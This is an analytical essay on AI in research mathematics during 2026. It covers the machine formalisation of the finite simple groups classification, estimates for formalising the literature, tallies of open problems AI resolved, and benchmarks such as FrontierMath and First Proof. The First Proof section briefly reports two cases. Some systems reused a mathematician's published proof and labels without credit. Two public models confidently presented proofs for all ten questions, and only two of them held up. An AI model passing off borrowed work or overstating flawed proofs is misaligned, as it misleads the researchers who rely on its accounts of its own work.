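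About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but closing a remaining gap took another 1,221 pages, which appeared in 2004 (机器之心, *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, 2026). By 2015 a group of mathematicians was part way through rewriting the whole proof (Thomas, *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, 2015). *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) uses the proof's history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

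A team led by Georges Gonthier finished formalising one part in 2012, after six years of work. That part is the theorem that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into the simplest building blocks, and its proof on paper is about 255 pages long. In November 2024 a participant in the Lean community's online chat thought asking people to formalise the rest would be hopeless, and suggested the task as a standard challenge for AI.

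Axiom Math met that challenge less than two years later. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). People played a larger part than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

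The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious departures from the published record. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on. John Walter's 1986 proof includes a claim that is false for the group $PSL_2(49)$. The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to find another route, which uses a theory that Solomon published in 1976 and a new result about groups. So even after the 2004 repair, the classification relied on at least one incorrect published argument.

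### An estimate for the whole literature

Axiom's project covered 15,000 pages in 24 days, or 625 pages a day. Suppose that the average publication is 20 pages long. The whole literature is then 90 million pages, and one effort of this kind would take

$$\frac{4{,}500{,}000 \times 20}{625} = 144{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 394 \text{ years}.$$

A hundred such efforts in parallel would take about four years. Changing the assumptions gives very different answers:

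| Assumption changed | One effort | A hundred in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 394 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 pages per publication | 197 years | 2 years |
| The classification has 10,000 pages | 591 years | 5.9 years |
| Agents work ten times as fast | 39 years | 5 months |
| Same pages per day as the Fermat project | 21,000 years | 210 years |

The third row reflects a disagreement, since Scientific American reports that some people put the classification closer to 10,000 pages. Using that figure changes the result by only half, as would a moderate error in the average length of a publication.

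The last row is misleading because it counts only the 129 pages of Wiles's paper, although the agents spent most of their effort during the 11 days on the earlier mathematics it depends on. The classification needs far less background. Including the background can make a formalisation much longer. For OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture about distances, Asher reports that a version that assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, took 33,000 lines, while a version with no such assumptions took 1.2 million. If the background went into a shared library, later papers in the same field could cite it with almost no extra work.

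How compactly the agents write is also very uncertain. Axiom used about 2,870 lines for each printed page, and at that rate the whole literature would need nearly 260 billion lines. Lichtman's 10 billion lines would allow only about 110 per page. Other projects suggest that much shorter code is possible. AI agents formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in 130,000 lines, about 260 per page, and the Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000. At the Fermat project's 2.3 cents per line, 10 billion lines would cost about $230 million and 260 billion would cost about $6 billion. But compact code could cost more per line, because agents have to shorten it.

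Speed matters most, especially if it keeps improving. If a single effort doubled its speed every year, it would finish after $T$ years, where

$$\frac{2^T - 1}{\ln 2} = 394, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \approx 8.$$

If mathematicians publish 100,000 new papers a year, about nine of the hundred efforts would be needed just to keep up, and the estimate would rise from four years to 4.3.

Finishing within a few years is therefore plausible for the weaker version of claim 1, but it would take either about a hundred projects of Axiom's size or much faster agents. A hundred projects could not all run independently, because many papers depend on definitions that another team would have to write first. At Axiom's staffing, they would also need about 3,100 people. These figures come from two projects on famous proofs that experts had already studied closely, so badly written papers on obscure subjects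 may be harder for agents.

### Errors and folklore

The classification had about one serious error per 440 pages. At that rate, the rest of the literature would contain roughly 200,000. The true number could be higher, since most papers have had fewer careful readers. Errors also turn up in much better-known work. Wheeler told other users of the proof system Metamath that, during Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, Antoine Chambert-Loir had found a mistake in a proof about 60 years old. OpenAI's October release has already lost three papers to a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

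Mathematicians quickly repaired the mistake that Chambert-Loir found, and Axiom completed the classification despite all 34 problems. Errors in the literature would slow formalisation, but finding them is one of the best reasons to do it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) include repairing and formalising the literature among the jobs mathematicians could do with AI.

Folklore, meaning facts that specialists know but nobody has properly written down, is harder to handle. Language models can supply some of it. During the Fermat run, Claude tried to recall why one step needs special care when the prime is 5, worked out the reason and confirmed that it caused no problem. But the Fermat proof is famous and has many published explanations. A model may have almost nothing to learn from on a subject that only a few people ever studied. Axiom could ask Lyons and Solomon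 for help, but the experts on many older papers are dead.

### One library or many separate proofs

The Fermat proof, the Erdős disproof and a proof about packing spheres each rebuilt their own background mathematics in incompatible forms. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the Fermat proof's code, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

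The agents also proved many results only in the special cases they needed. For example, the project's documentation warns against citing its version of Ribet's theorem as a formalisation of the general theorem, so Ribet's paper still has no faithful formalisation. Much of the literature behind the most famous theorems may therefore remain unformalised even after those theorems have been formalised.

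Lichtman proposes a single library that defines each concept once and links each formal statement to the published result it represents. People would have to agree on the definitions, which takes time. Mathlib's contribution page listed more than 2,600 open proposals in mid-2026, and contributors are expected to understand everything an AI has written for them.

Avigad and colleagues doubt that people can simply tidy up AI-generated code afterwards. In February 2026 the company Math Inc produced a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already formalising. That team found cleaning up the company's code more trouble than starting again, so it wrote its own, still with a lot of help from AI.

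### Checking millions of statements

For the Fermat proof, people had to check only the final statement, because a misformalised lemma along the way does no harm if Lean accepts the whole proof. Formalising the literature would require people to compare every theorem with the original paper, because somebody may want to cite any of them.

Suppose a mathematician needs half an hour to check the main theorem of one publication. Checking 4.5 million publications would take 2.25 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of full-time work. A thousand people could finish in a little over a year, but they would have to know both Lean and the relevant subject. AI systems could do most of the checking and pass doubtful cases to people. Several AI systems should check each statement, because in the Fermat run one reviewing agent missed some false lemmas that another later caught.

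Such checking has barely begun. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's October papers. In August, Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry that accepts Lean proofs and aims to make clear whether they establish the results people claim for them.

### Keeping the code working

Updates to Lean and Mathlib can break old code. Moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33 meant changing 26% of its proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. At the same rate, a library of 10 billion lines would need more than four million such repairs. Mayeux considers compatibility between versions fundamental, because mathematicians will not put time into code that may be useless in a few years.

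A finished archive could avoid the problem by staying on an old version of Lean. That would be enough for the weaker version of claim 1, but people could not easily combine the archive with newer work. To stay useful, the library would need repairs after every major update. AI agents could probably do most of them, but somebody would have to pay for them.

A very large library would also be slow to build. Building the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine. At the same rate, 10 billion lines would take that machine about six months. Asher argues that a library of this size would need software that Lean does not yet have, such as tools for sharing the work among many computers.

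### Who would pay, and who has started

Lichtman has proposed the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, a joint effort by universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments that he compares to the Human Genome Project. Asher endorsed the plan in September 2026 and wants the resulting library to be public and independent of any one company. He acknowledges that nobody has established how large the library must be or when it could be finished.

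The field has enough private money to make the lower cost estimate realistic. Axiom alone raised $200 million in March 2026. But a company gains more publicity from formalising Fermat's Last Theorem than from formalising thousands of forgotten papers, and its investors may not want to maintain a free library for decades. Philanthropic funding is smaller so far. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Even if it all went to formalisation, it would cover less than 7% of the $230 million.

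Avigad and colleagues worry about formalising everything in a hurry, because a failed grand project could discourage good research and make a second attempt difficult. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes a more limited project, the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them. These statements would give later provers reliable targets.

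Google DeepMind has also started formalising proofs. Its Formal Papers project contains AI-generated formalisations of thousands of research papers in 42 collections of code, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*, published in December 2026. People still need to review the results. Even 4,500 finished papers would be a thousandth of the publications MathSciNet lists.

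## How many of the known open problems has AI resolved?

The answer depends on which list of problems is used. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, about a third got an answer between June and early December 2026. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems for its October release, and the model fully solved about 6% of them. In late November, Left to Solve, a website that gives open problems to people's AI agents, listed 57,410 problems. The few hundred that AI solved in 2026 would make up less than 1% of a collection that size.

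Claim 2 covers only the problems that people care about. There are far more than 100 of those, but nobody cares much about most of the 57,410, so testing the claim would require a list of more than 100 problems but fewer than 57,410.

### The main results of 2026

- In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Place $n$ points in a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the count stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.
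- On 19 July Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared. A map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. One can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning.
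- Two more disproofs followed in late July, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounts. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, 30 years old, was about sending goods through a network without splitting any shipment. The Maxwell conjecture, 153 years old, was about how many points there can be where the forces from several electric charges cancel out.
- On 1 August OpenAI published ten results. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that the main question in each case had seen no progress for at least a decade.
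- September brought the blowup proofs for the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations.
- On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 papers. On 26 October it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and people had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.
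- In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.
- On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a complex space with any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation maps some smaller subspace into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether this also holds in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions, for closed subspaces and transformations that stretch vectors by a limited amount. Claude built a transformation for which it fails.

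These results are hard to combine into a single total. The local smoothing proof settled three well-known conjectures, so it could count as one result or three. OpenAI said each of its ten August results "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem, so some of the ten may not have fully resolved their problem.

### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October offers the best evidence about success rates, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group concerns one problem, so the number of results is 722 in some accounts and 372 in others.

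Leech and colleagues report the company's own breakdown of the 372, which gives the following rates:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 10% | 0.9% |
| **Any published result** | **372** | **100%** | **9.3%** |
| No published result | about 3,630 | – | 90.7% |

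The relevant figure for claim 2 is 5.9%, because solving a special case leaves the original question open. That rate also reflects brief attempts. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computing. The model might well have solved more problems with more time on each, or with several agents working together.

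Other success rates vary widely. When OpenAI published its ten August results, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), later passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems in total, which would make its success rate 2%. In another announcement before October, OpenAI reported a rate of 45%. The difference between these rates need not reflect a change in one model's ability, since a company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems.

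### What a solution costs

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro is worth between $100 and $1,000. That covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used as much computing, the 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and the cost per full solution was

$$\frac{\$400{,}000}{234} \approx \$1{,}700 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{\$4{,}000{,}000}{234} \approx \$17{,}000.$$

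Even the higher figure would pay a young researcher for only a few months. The ten August results were cheaper still by OpenAI's estimate, at $2,000 in total, or $200 each. But if the company made 500 attempts, as rumoured, and each cost $200, it spent about $10,000 per result.

These costs exclude the work of checking and explaining the proofs, but they are low enough that AI companies can afford to try every problem on any reasonable list, probably several times.

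### How many of the October proofs are right?

OpenAI withdrew the three papers with the sign error within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October it had repaired another 14. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level. But four days is very little time to read hundreds of technical papers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many mistakes remain.

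Formal proofs are more reassuring. In October, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. In November, Buzzard gave a figure of around 45% for papers with any Lean code. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them, and because code that covers only part of a paper would count towards the November figure but not the October one. The 45% success rate from OpenAI's earlier announcement is unrelated to either.

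More than half the papers therefore rely on readers to find any errors. If one in ten full solutions were wrong, AI would still have solved over 200 of the problems in a single release, and the success rate would fall from 5.9% to 5.3%.

### Large and small results

Counting solutions can mislead because it gives every problem the same weight. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) starts his favourites from the October release with the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is as hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does as it is to solve the hardest problems in NP. Another paper proves that programs with very little memory gain no power from making random choices, which a whole community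 of researchers had tried to show.

A third result breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Until now, the fastest known method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers took a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$. The new one takes about

$$n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$$

steps, give or take some nines in the exponent. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice. Its interest lies in the discovery that the old limit was not a real limit, and somebody may now find a much larger improvement.

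The release also includes an answer to a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and it is the opposite of what most experts expected. A count of resolved problems gives each of these four results the same weight as the solution of a problem that perhaps ten people had ever thought about.

### The 100 most discussed problems

One way to give important problems more weight is to rank them by how often papers mention them, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) does. Of the top 100 open problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis was published on 2 December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

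The count includes every solution, whoever found it. But people resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in 34 years, less than one a year, so without AI they would probably have resolved at most one in six months. Nearly all of the 32 must therefore be due to AI, or to people working with it.

This ranking has an advantage over OpenAI's figures because no AI company chose the problems. But mentions measure fame and usefulness as well as importance. Thousands of papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because they assume it. A deep question in a small field gets few mentions because few people work there, and a problem without an agreed name is hard to count.

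djbinder also tested a popular explanation for AI's success, that it mainly finds counterexamples. A machine can search through a great many candidates, and one that works is often easy to check. In August this looked right. The year's most famous results so far, on unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture and the Maxwell conjecture, were all disproofs, and the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* made counterexamples one of its two categories of AI results. But among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up only about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade. OpenAI's October release has almost the same share, with 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21%.

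So the explanation fitted only the first few results. The essay's other category, known techniques applied in new places, is harder to test by counting, because someone has to read each proof and judge how new its ideas are.

### A ranking by language models

ProofAtlas, a website that tracks progress in mathematics, uses AI to judge the importance of problems directly. For its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs and select the more important one. The criteria are what a solution would mean for the field, how far it would reach into other fields, how famous the problem is and whether it has practical uses. A statistical model combines the comparisons into a ranking of 1,273 problems, from which the site takes the top 500. Comparisons by OpenAI and Anthropic models have a weight of 1, and those by models from two Chinese developers have weights of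 0.95 and 0.90.

ProofAtlas tests the ranking's stability by recalculating it 1,000 times from random samples of the comparisons. This shows how much a problem's rank depends on which comparisons the models happened to make, but it cannot detect errors common to the models' judgements of importance. For example, the models may rank problems higher simply because they appear often in the training data, in which case the ranking would resemble djbinder's count of mentions more than it seems to. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus.

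According to Leech and colleagues, the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems, or 18%. This doesn't conflict with djbinder's 32%, because the 18% counts one company's release against a longer list, while the 32% counts everybody's results over six months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

The list also shows why "open" can be too crude a label. In the edition of 6 October, 243 of the 500 entries are open with some special cases solved, and 238 are simply open. Another 11 have a disputed solution, six have a claimed solution under review, and the remaining two have only conditional ranks. Solved problems are removed from the list but stay available with the ranks they had in earlier editions. Measuring progress therefore requires keeping an old edition and counting how many of its problems have since been removed.

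### Erdős's problems

Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems is a useful comparison because it mixes famous questions with very obscure ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, between five and six a month, though some of those changes only recorded old solutions.

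Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the share of listed problems with an answer had risen from 35.5% to 47.2% by September 2026. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI, because the dates show when the database changed, not who or what solved the problem. Still, more than half the list was unresolved after several months in which anyone with a subscription could try a capable model on it. Many of these problems are not famous and carry no prize, and perhaps nobody has tried a strong model on some of them for more than a few minutes.

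### Thirteen months to finish the list?

If 32 of the top 100 problems took six months, the other 68 at the same pace would take

$$\frac{68}{32} \times 6 \approx 12.8 \text{ months},$$

so the list would be finished around the end of 2027. The calculation assumes that none of the 68 had been solved before the six months began. If some had, fewer remain and the date moves forward.

The starting point matters more. Six months is almost exactly the length of the wave of AI results, which began in mid-May. If no problem in the top 100 was resolved between January and May, using all eleven months of 2026 as the base raises the estimate from 13 months to about 23.

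A constant number of solutions every six months is also a strange thing to expect, because it means that each remaining problem becomes more likely to fall as the list gets shorter. It would be more natural to suppose that every open problem has the same 32% chance of being solved in any six months. The expected number left after $t$ further half-years is then

$$68 \times 0.68^{\,t},$$

which is 31 after a year and falls below one only after about five and a half years.

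Even this is probably too optimistic, since the problems that remain unsolved tend to be the harder ones. If 40 of the original 100 problems each had a 70% chance of being solved in any six-month period, and the other 60 had a 7% chance, we would expect about 32 solutions in the first six months, which matches the actual number, but only about 12 in the second six months and 6 in the third.

| Assumption | Left after another year | Fewer than one left after |
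|---|---|---|
| 32 solutions every six months | 4 | 13 months |
| Each problem has a 32% chance every six months | 31 | 5.5 years |
| 40 easier problems and 60 harder ones | 49 | 28 years |

All three assumptions fit what has happened so far, and they give dates between 2027 and the 2050s. One half-year of data is not enough to show which is right.

The last two rows assume that AI stops improving, which is at least as doubtful as the assumption behind the first row. Suppose the chance of solving each of the harder problems doubled every six months, from 7% to 14%, 28% and then 56%. About 15 of those 60 problems would be left after eighteen months. The pace of the next year therefore depends on whether models improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, as they did in 2026. OpenAI tried other major problems without success before August, according to Noam Brown, and by October it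 had solved many that nobody had expected to be solved so soon.

Solutions also arrive in clusters, which makes any pace measured over a few months unreliable. One release in October accounted for 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems, and one proof later that month settled three central conjectures in analysis. A single new idea could resolve several problems on djbinder's list at once. The list could also go unchanged for months if a company used its computing power for something else.

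The estimate also depends on how famous the problems are. AI companies get more attention for solving problems that people have heard of, so they have probably tried hardest on the ones at the top of such lists. Both AI and people may have put much less effort into less famous problems, and some of these may be easy. At Left to Solve, people's agents had produced 368 Lean proofs by 26 November, mostly of known results, and had solved no open problems. The lack of solutions is weak evidence that the open problems are hard, because all 368 proofs had arrived in the previous 24 hours.

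The missing evidence about failures is a more serious problem. A list of the roughly 3,630 problems on which OpenAI's model got no publishable result would show how many of the remaining 68 it has already tried without success. If it has tried most of them, the 7% group in the example above is probably closer to the truth than a uniform 32%. If it has tried only a few, many easy successes may still be to come.

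Claim 2 is true only if all 100 problems are solved. Even if an AI system solved 99 of them by next Christmas, the claim would still be false for as long as P versus NP stayed open.

### What remains open

Four of the seven Millennium problems appear to be unsolved. Pagel noted on 30 November that Perelman had solved one before 2026 and that two more had claimed solutions this year, and Left to Solve still listed four million-dollar prizes a few days earlier. The four are:

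- P versus NP, the modern form of Gödel's question about how quickly a machine could find proofs.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which links the number of rational points on an elliptic curve to the behaviour of a function much like the zeta function.
- The Hodge conjecture, which is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes also defined by polynomial equations.
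- The Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the kind of theory that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, together with a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

Left to Solve gives P versus NP, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the extended Riemann hypothesis its highest difficulty score, 100 out of 100. Alpöge nevertheless expects his method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, the site's scores reflect how long people have failed to solve a problem more than how long AI will need.

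The abc conjecture also remains open, or at least disputed. The 6 October edition of ProofAtlas's list includes several other old questions that are easy to state, including Goldbach's conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July depended on a bug in Lean. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour.

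An entry on such a list is only moderate evidence that a problem is still open. ProofAtlas has separately dated notes on the status of only 148 of its 500 entries. The October edition has two entries on removing randomness from programs with little memory, and one of the proofs OpenAI released the same day was on that subject. The evidence is much stronger for the Millennium problems, because a solution to any of them would be front-page news within hours.

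### Will mathematicians run out of good problems?

If AI keeps resolving open problems at anything like its recent pace, mathematicians may start to worry about running out of good ones. In September Terence Tao warned that good, fruitful open problems were being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce (reposted in Willison, 2026). A good problem is hard enough to need a new idea but close enough to existing knowledge that people can make progress, and a field may take decades to find one.

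The number of open problems does not settle this. At 372 problems per release, OpenAI would need more than 150 releases like October's to get through a collection the size of Left to Solve's, but that collection includes minor variants of known problems and patterns somebody noticed in a sequence of numbers, which few people would organise a research programme around.

A better reply is that solutions produce new questions. Suppose there are $G$ good open problems, and each solution leads to $r$ new ones on average. After $k$ solutions the number of good problems is

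$$G - k + rk = G - (1-r)\,k.$$

The supply of open problems grows if $r$ is greater than 1, however quickly AI solves them, and shrinks with each solution if $r$ is less than 1. Historically, $r$ has probably been above 1 most of the time, since there are far more good open problems today than in Euler's time.

There are already signs that AI's solutions can lead to further research. OpenAI wrote in August that its disproof of the unit distance conjecture had inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. Within weeks of the October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, mathematicians began studying how many unknowns such equations need and turned to larger number systems. Aaronson has no doubt that experts could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in all 372 sets of papers, if and when they understood them.

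That condition may allow both sides to be right. Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without help from AI, and compared it to something written on psychedelics. An AI system can solve a problem in three hours, but people may need months or years to understand the solution well enough to see what to ask next. Even if every solution eventually leads to two good questions, the supply of questions will shrink in the meantime whenever AI solves problems faster than people understand the solutions. AI could shorten the delay by explaining proofs, or by suggesting new questions itself if it gets better at judging which ones are interesting.

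Bloom's plan for the Erdős problems suggests a more cheerful view, in which the goal of clearing away the easier problems is to show which ones are really hard. This works as long as some hard problems remain unsolved. It also assumes that mathematicians did not need the easier ones, though doctoral students often start with such problems, which take a few months of work and some skill but no great discovery.

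Tao also described a second threat to the supply, that researchers may stop sharing their most promising ideas. He wrote just after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, an effort that had begun with a rumour. If a rumour can prompt a company to solve a problem before the original project finishes, researchers have a reason for secrecy. Such secrecy would reverse a centuries-old tradition of open science, and Tao expected it to do serious long-term damage. It would also distort the counts, because every list discussed here depends on people publishing the questions they care about. If they publish only the ones they have given up on, AI's success rate on public lists will become less and less informative about claim 2.

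## What do benchmarks and expert judgement add?

Benchmarks show how often AI fails, which announcements of solved problems usually leave out. When five models each tried 68 difficult Erdős conjectures on a fixed budget, the best resolved two. But on 200 recent conjectures drawn at random, OpenAI's models offered an answer to more than 60%. The success rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems and how. Neither test measures whether an answer matters or contains a new idea. Experts have to judge that, and they often disagree.

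### What a controlled test adds

In his August essay, Tao reduced most of the public debate about AI's mathematical ability to the vague claim that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. A benchmark makes each part of that claim specific. Its organisers fix the problems and the budget in advance, allow no human help during the attempts and count every failure.

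In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list what is missing from most announcements. The first four points come from a lecture by Tao. Companies publicise successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts. Skilled users may have steered the model, and part of the solution may already have been in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models are rarely given the same problems. OpenAI's October release answered some of these concerns by disclosing how many problems the model had tried. But as Leech and colleagues point out, it included the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for how little guidance the model had on the rest.

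AI won gold medals in 2025 on new Olympiad problems, but these were meant for students to solve within hours, and their authors already knew the answers. Newer tests use questions from research.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a set of unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. It started early in 2026 with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians contribute problems they would like to see solved and rate how much a solution would matter:

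| Level | An example from the first set |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | A network that proves a lower bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that no large network can avoid |
| Solid result | A family of surfaces with as many singular points as one likes, in a number system where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Major advance | A polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of $M_{23}$, one of the 26 exceptional simple groups |
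| Breakthrough | An algorithm that decides whether one can untie a knot by passing the string through itself once |

Contributors also guess how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. Their answers range from a few weeks to ten years.

The checking programs work because some objects are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order $n$ is an $n$-by-$n$ grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists whenever $n$ is a multiple of 4. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 668 had been the smallest unsettled order since 2005. A program can check a proposed grid of that order in a moment by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits. Some other problems require a method that works for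 every whole number. For these, the program tests the method on several large numbers for which nobody knew an answer. Passing the test is strong evidence that the method works, but it isn't a proof.

In August an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI. The $M_{23}$ problem was solved the same month, but one of the people involved said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI credited humans. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when a single tally is needed, so reclassifying a problem can raise the AI total without any new mathematics.

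The ratings have also changed. Epoch AI removed one problem in March and another in July because it decided solving them would not matter enough. It removed the knot problem, its original example of a breakthrough, because the program might not have recognised a correct answer. Other problems may have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that this is true of 10–40% of them, so failure on any one problem is weak evidence about AI's ability.

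According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, one purpose of the problem set is to provide a "denominator", the number of significant problems against which to compare AI's successes. However, its website has not displayed failed attempts since June.

### First Proof

Another way to rule out copied answers is to use problems that somebody has solved but not yet published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most were lemmas for longer papers, and each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted the proofs in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

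The first round was informal, and its results are hard to interpret. The Sociable reports that two public models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, of which two held up. OpenAI entered an unreleased model, and its *first proof submissions* acknowledges that staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that this broke the project's rules, although the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any. The organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS.

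The organisers therefore ran every system themselves in the second round, in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. The referees put each solution in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. A gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a second check. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories.

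The contributors had recorded beforehand how hard they thought their problems were. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about random processes, yet one system solved it in a new way that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on a geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. In these two cases, at least, the time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI.

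Richard Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" if AI solved his problem about a version of the Möbius strip in a way that did not resemble his own solution. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof of a related theorem. Some reused his terminology and labels without crediting him, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism if a person had done it.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of the third round on 14 October. Each of the ten problems had a known solution of at most 12 pages, and wrong answers now cost points. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) collects their scores:

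| System | Models it used | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on its own | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

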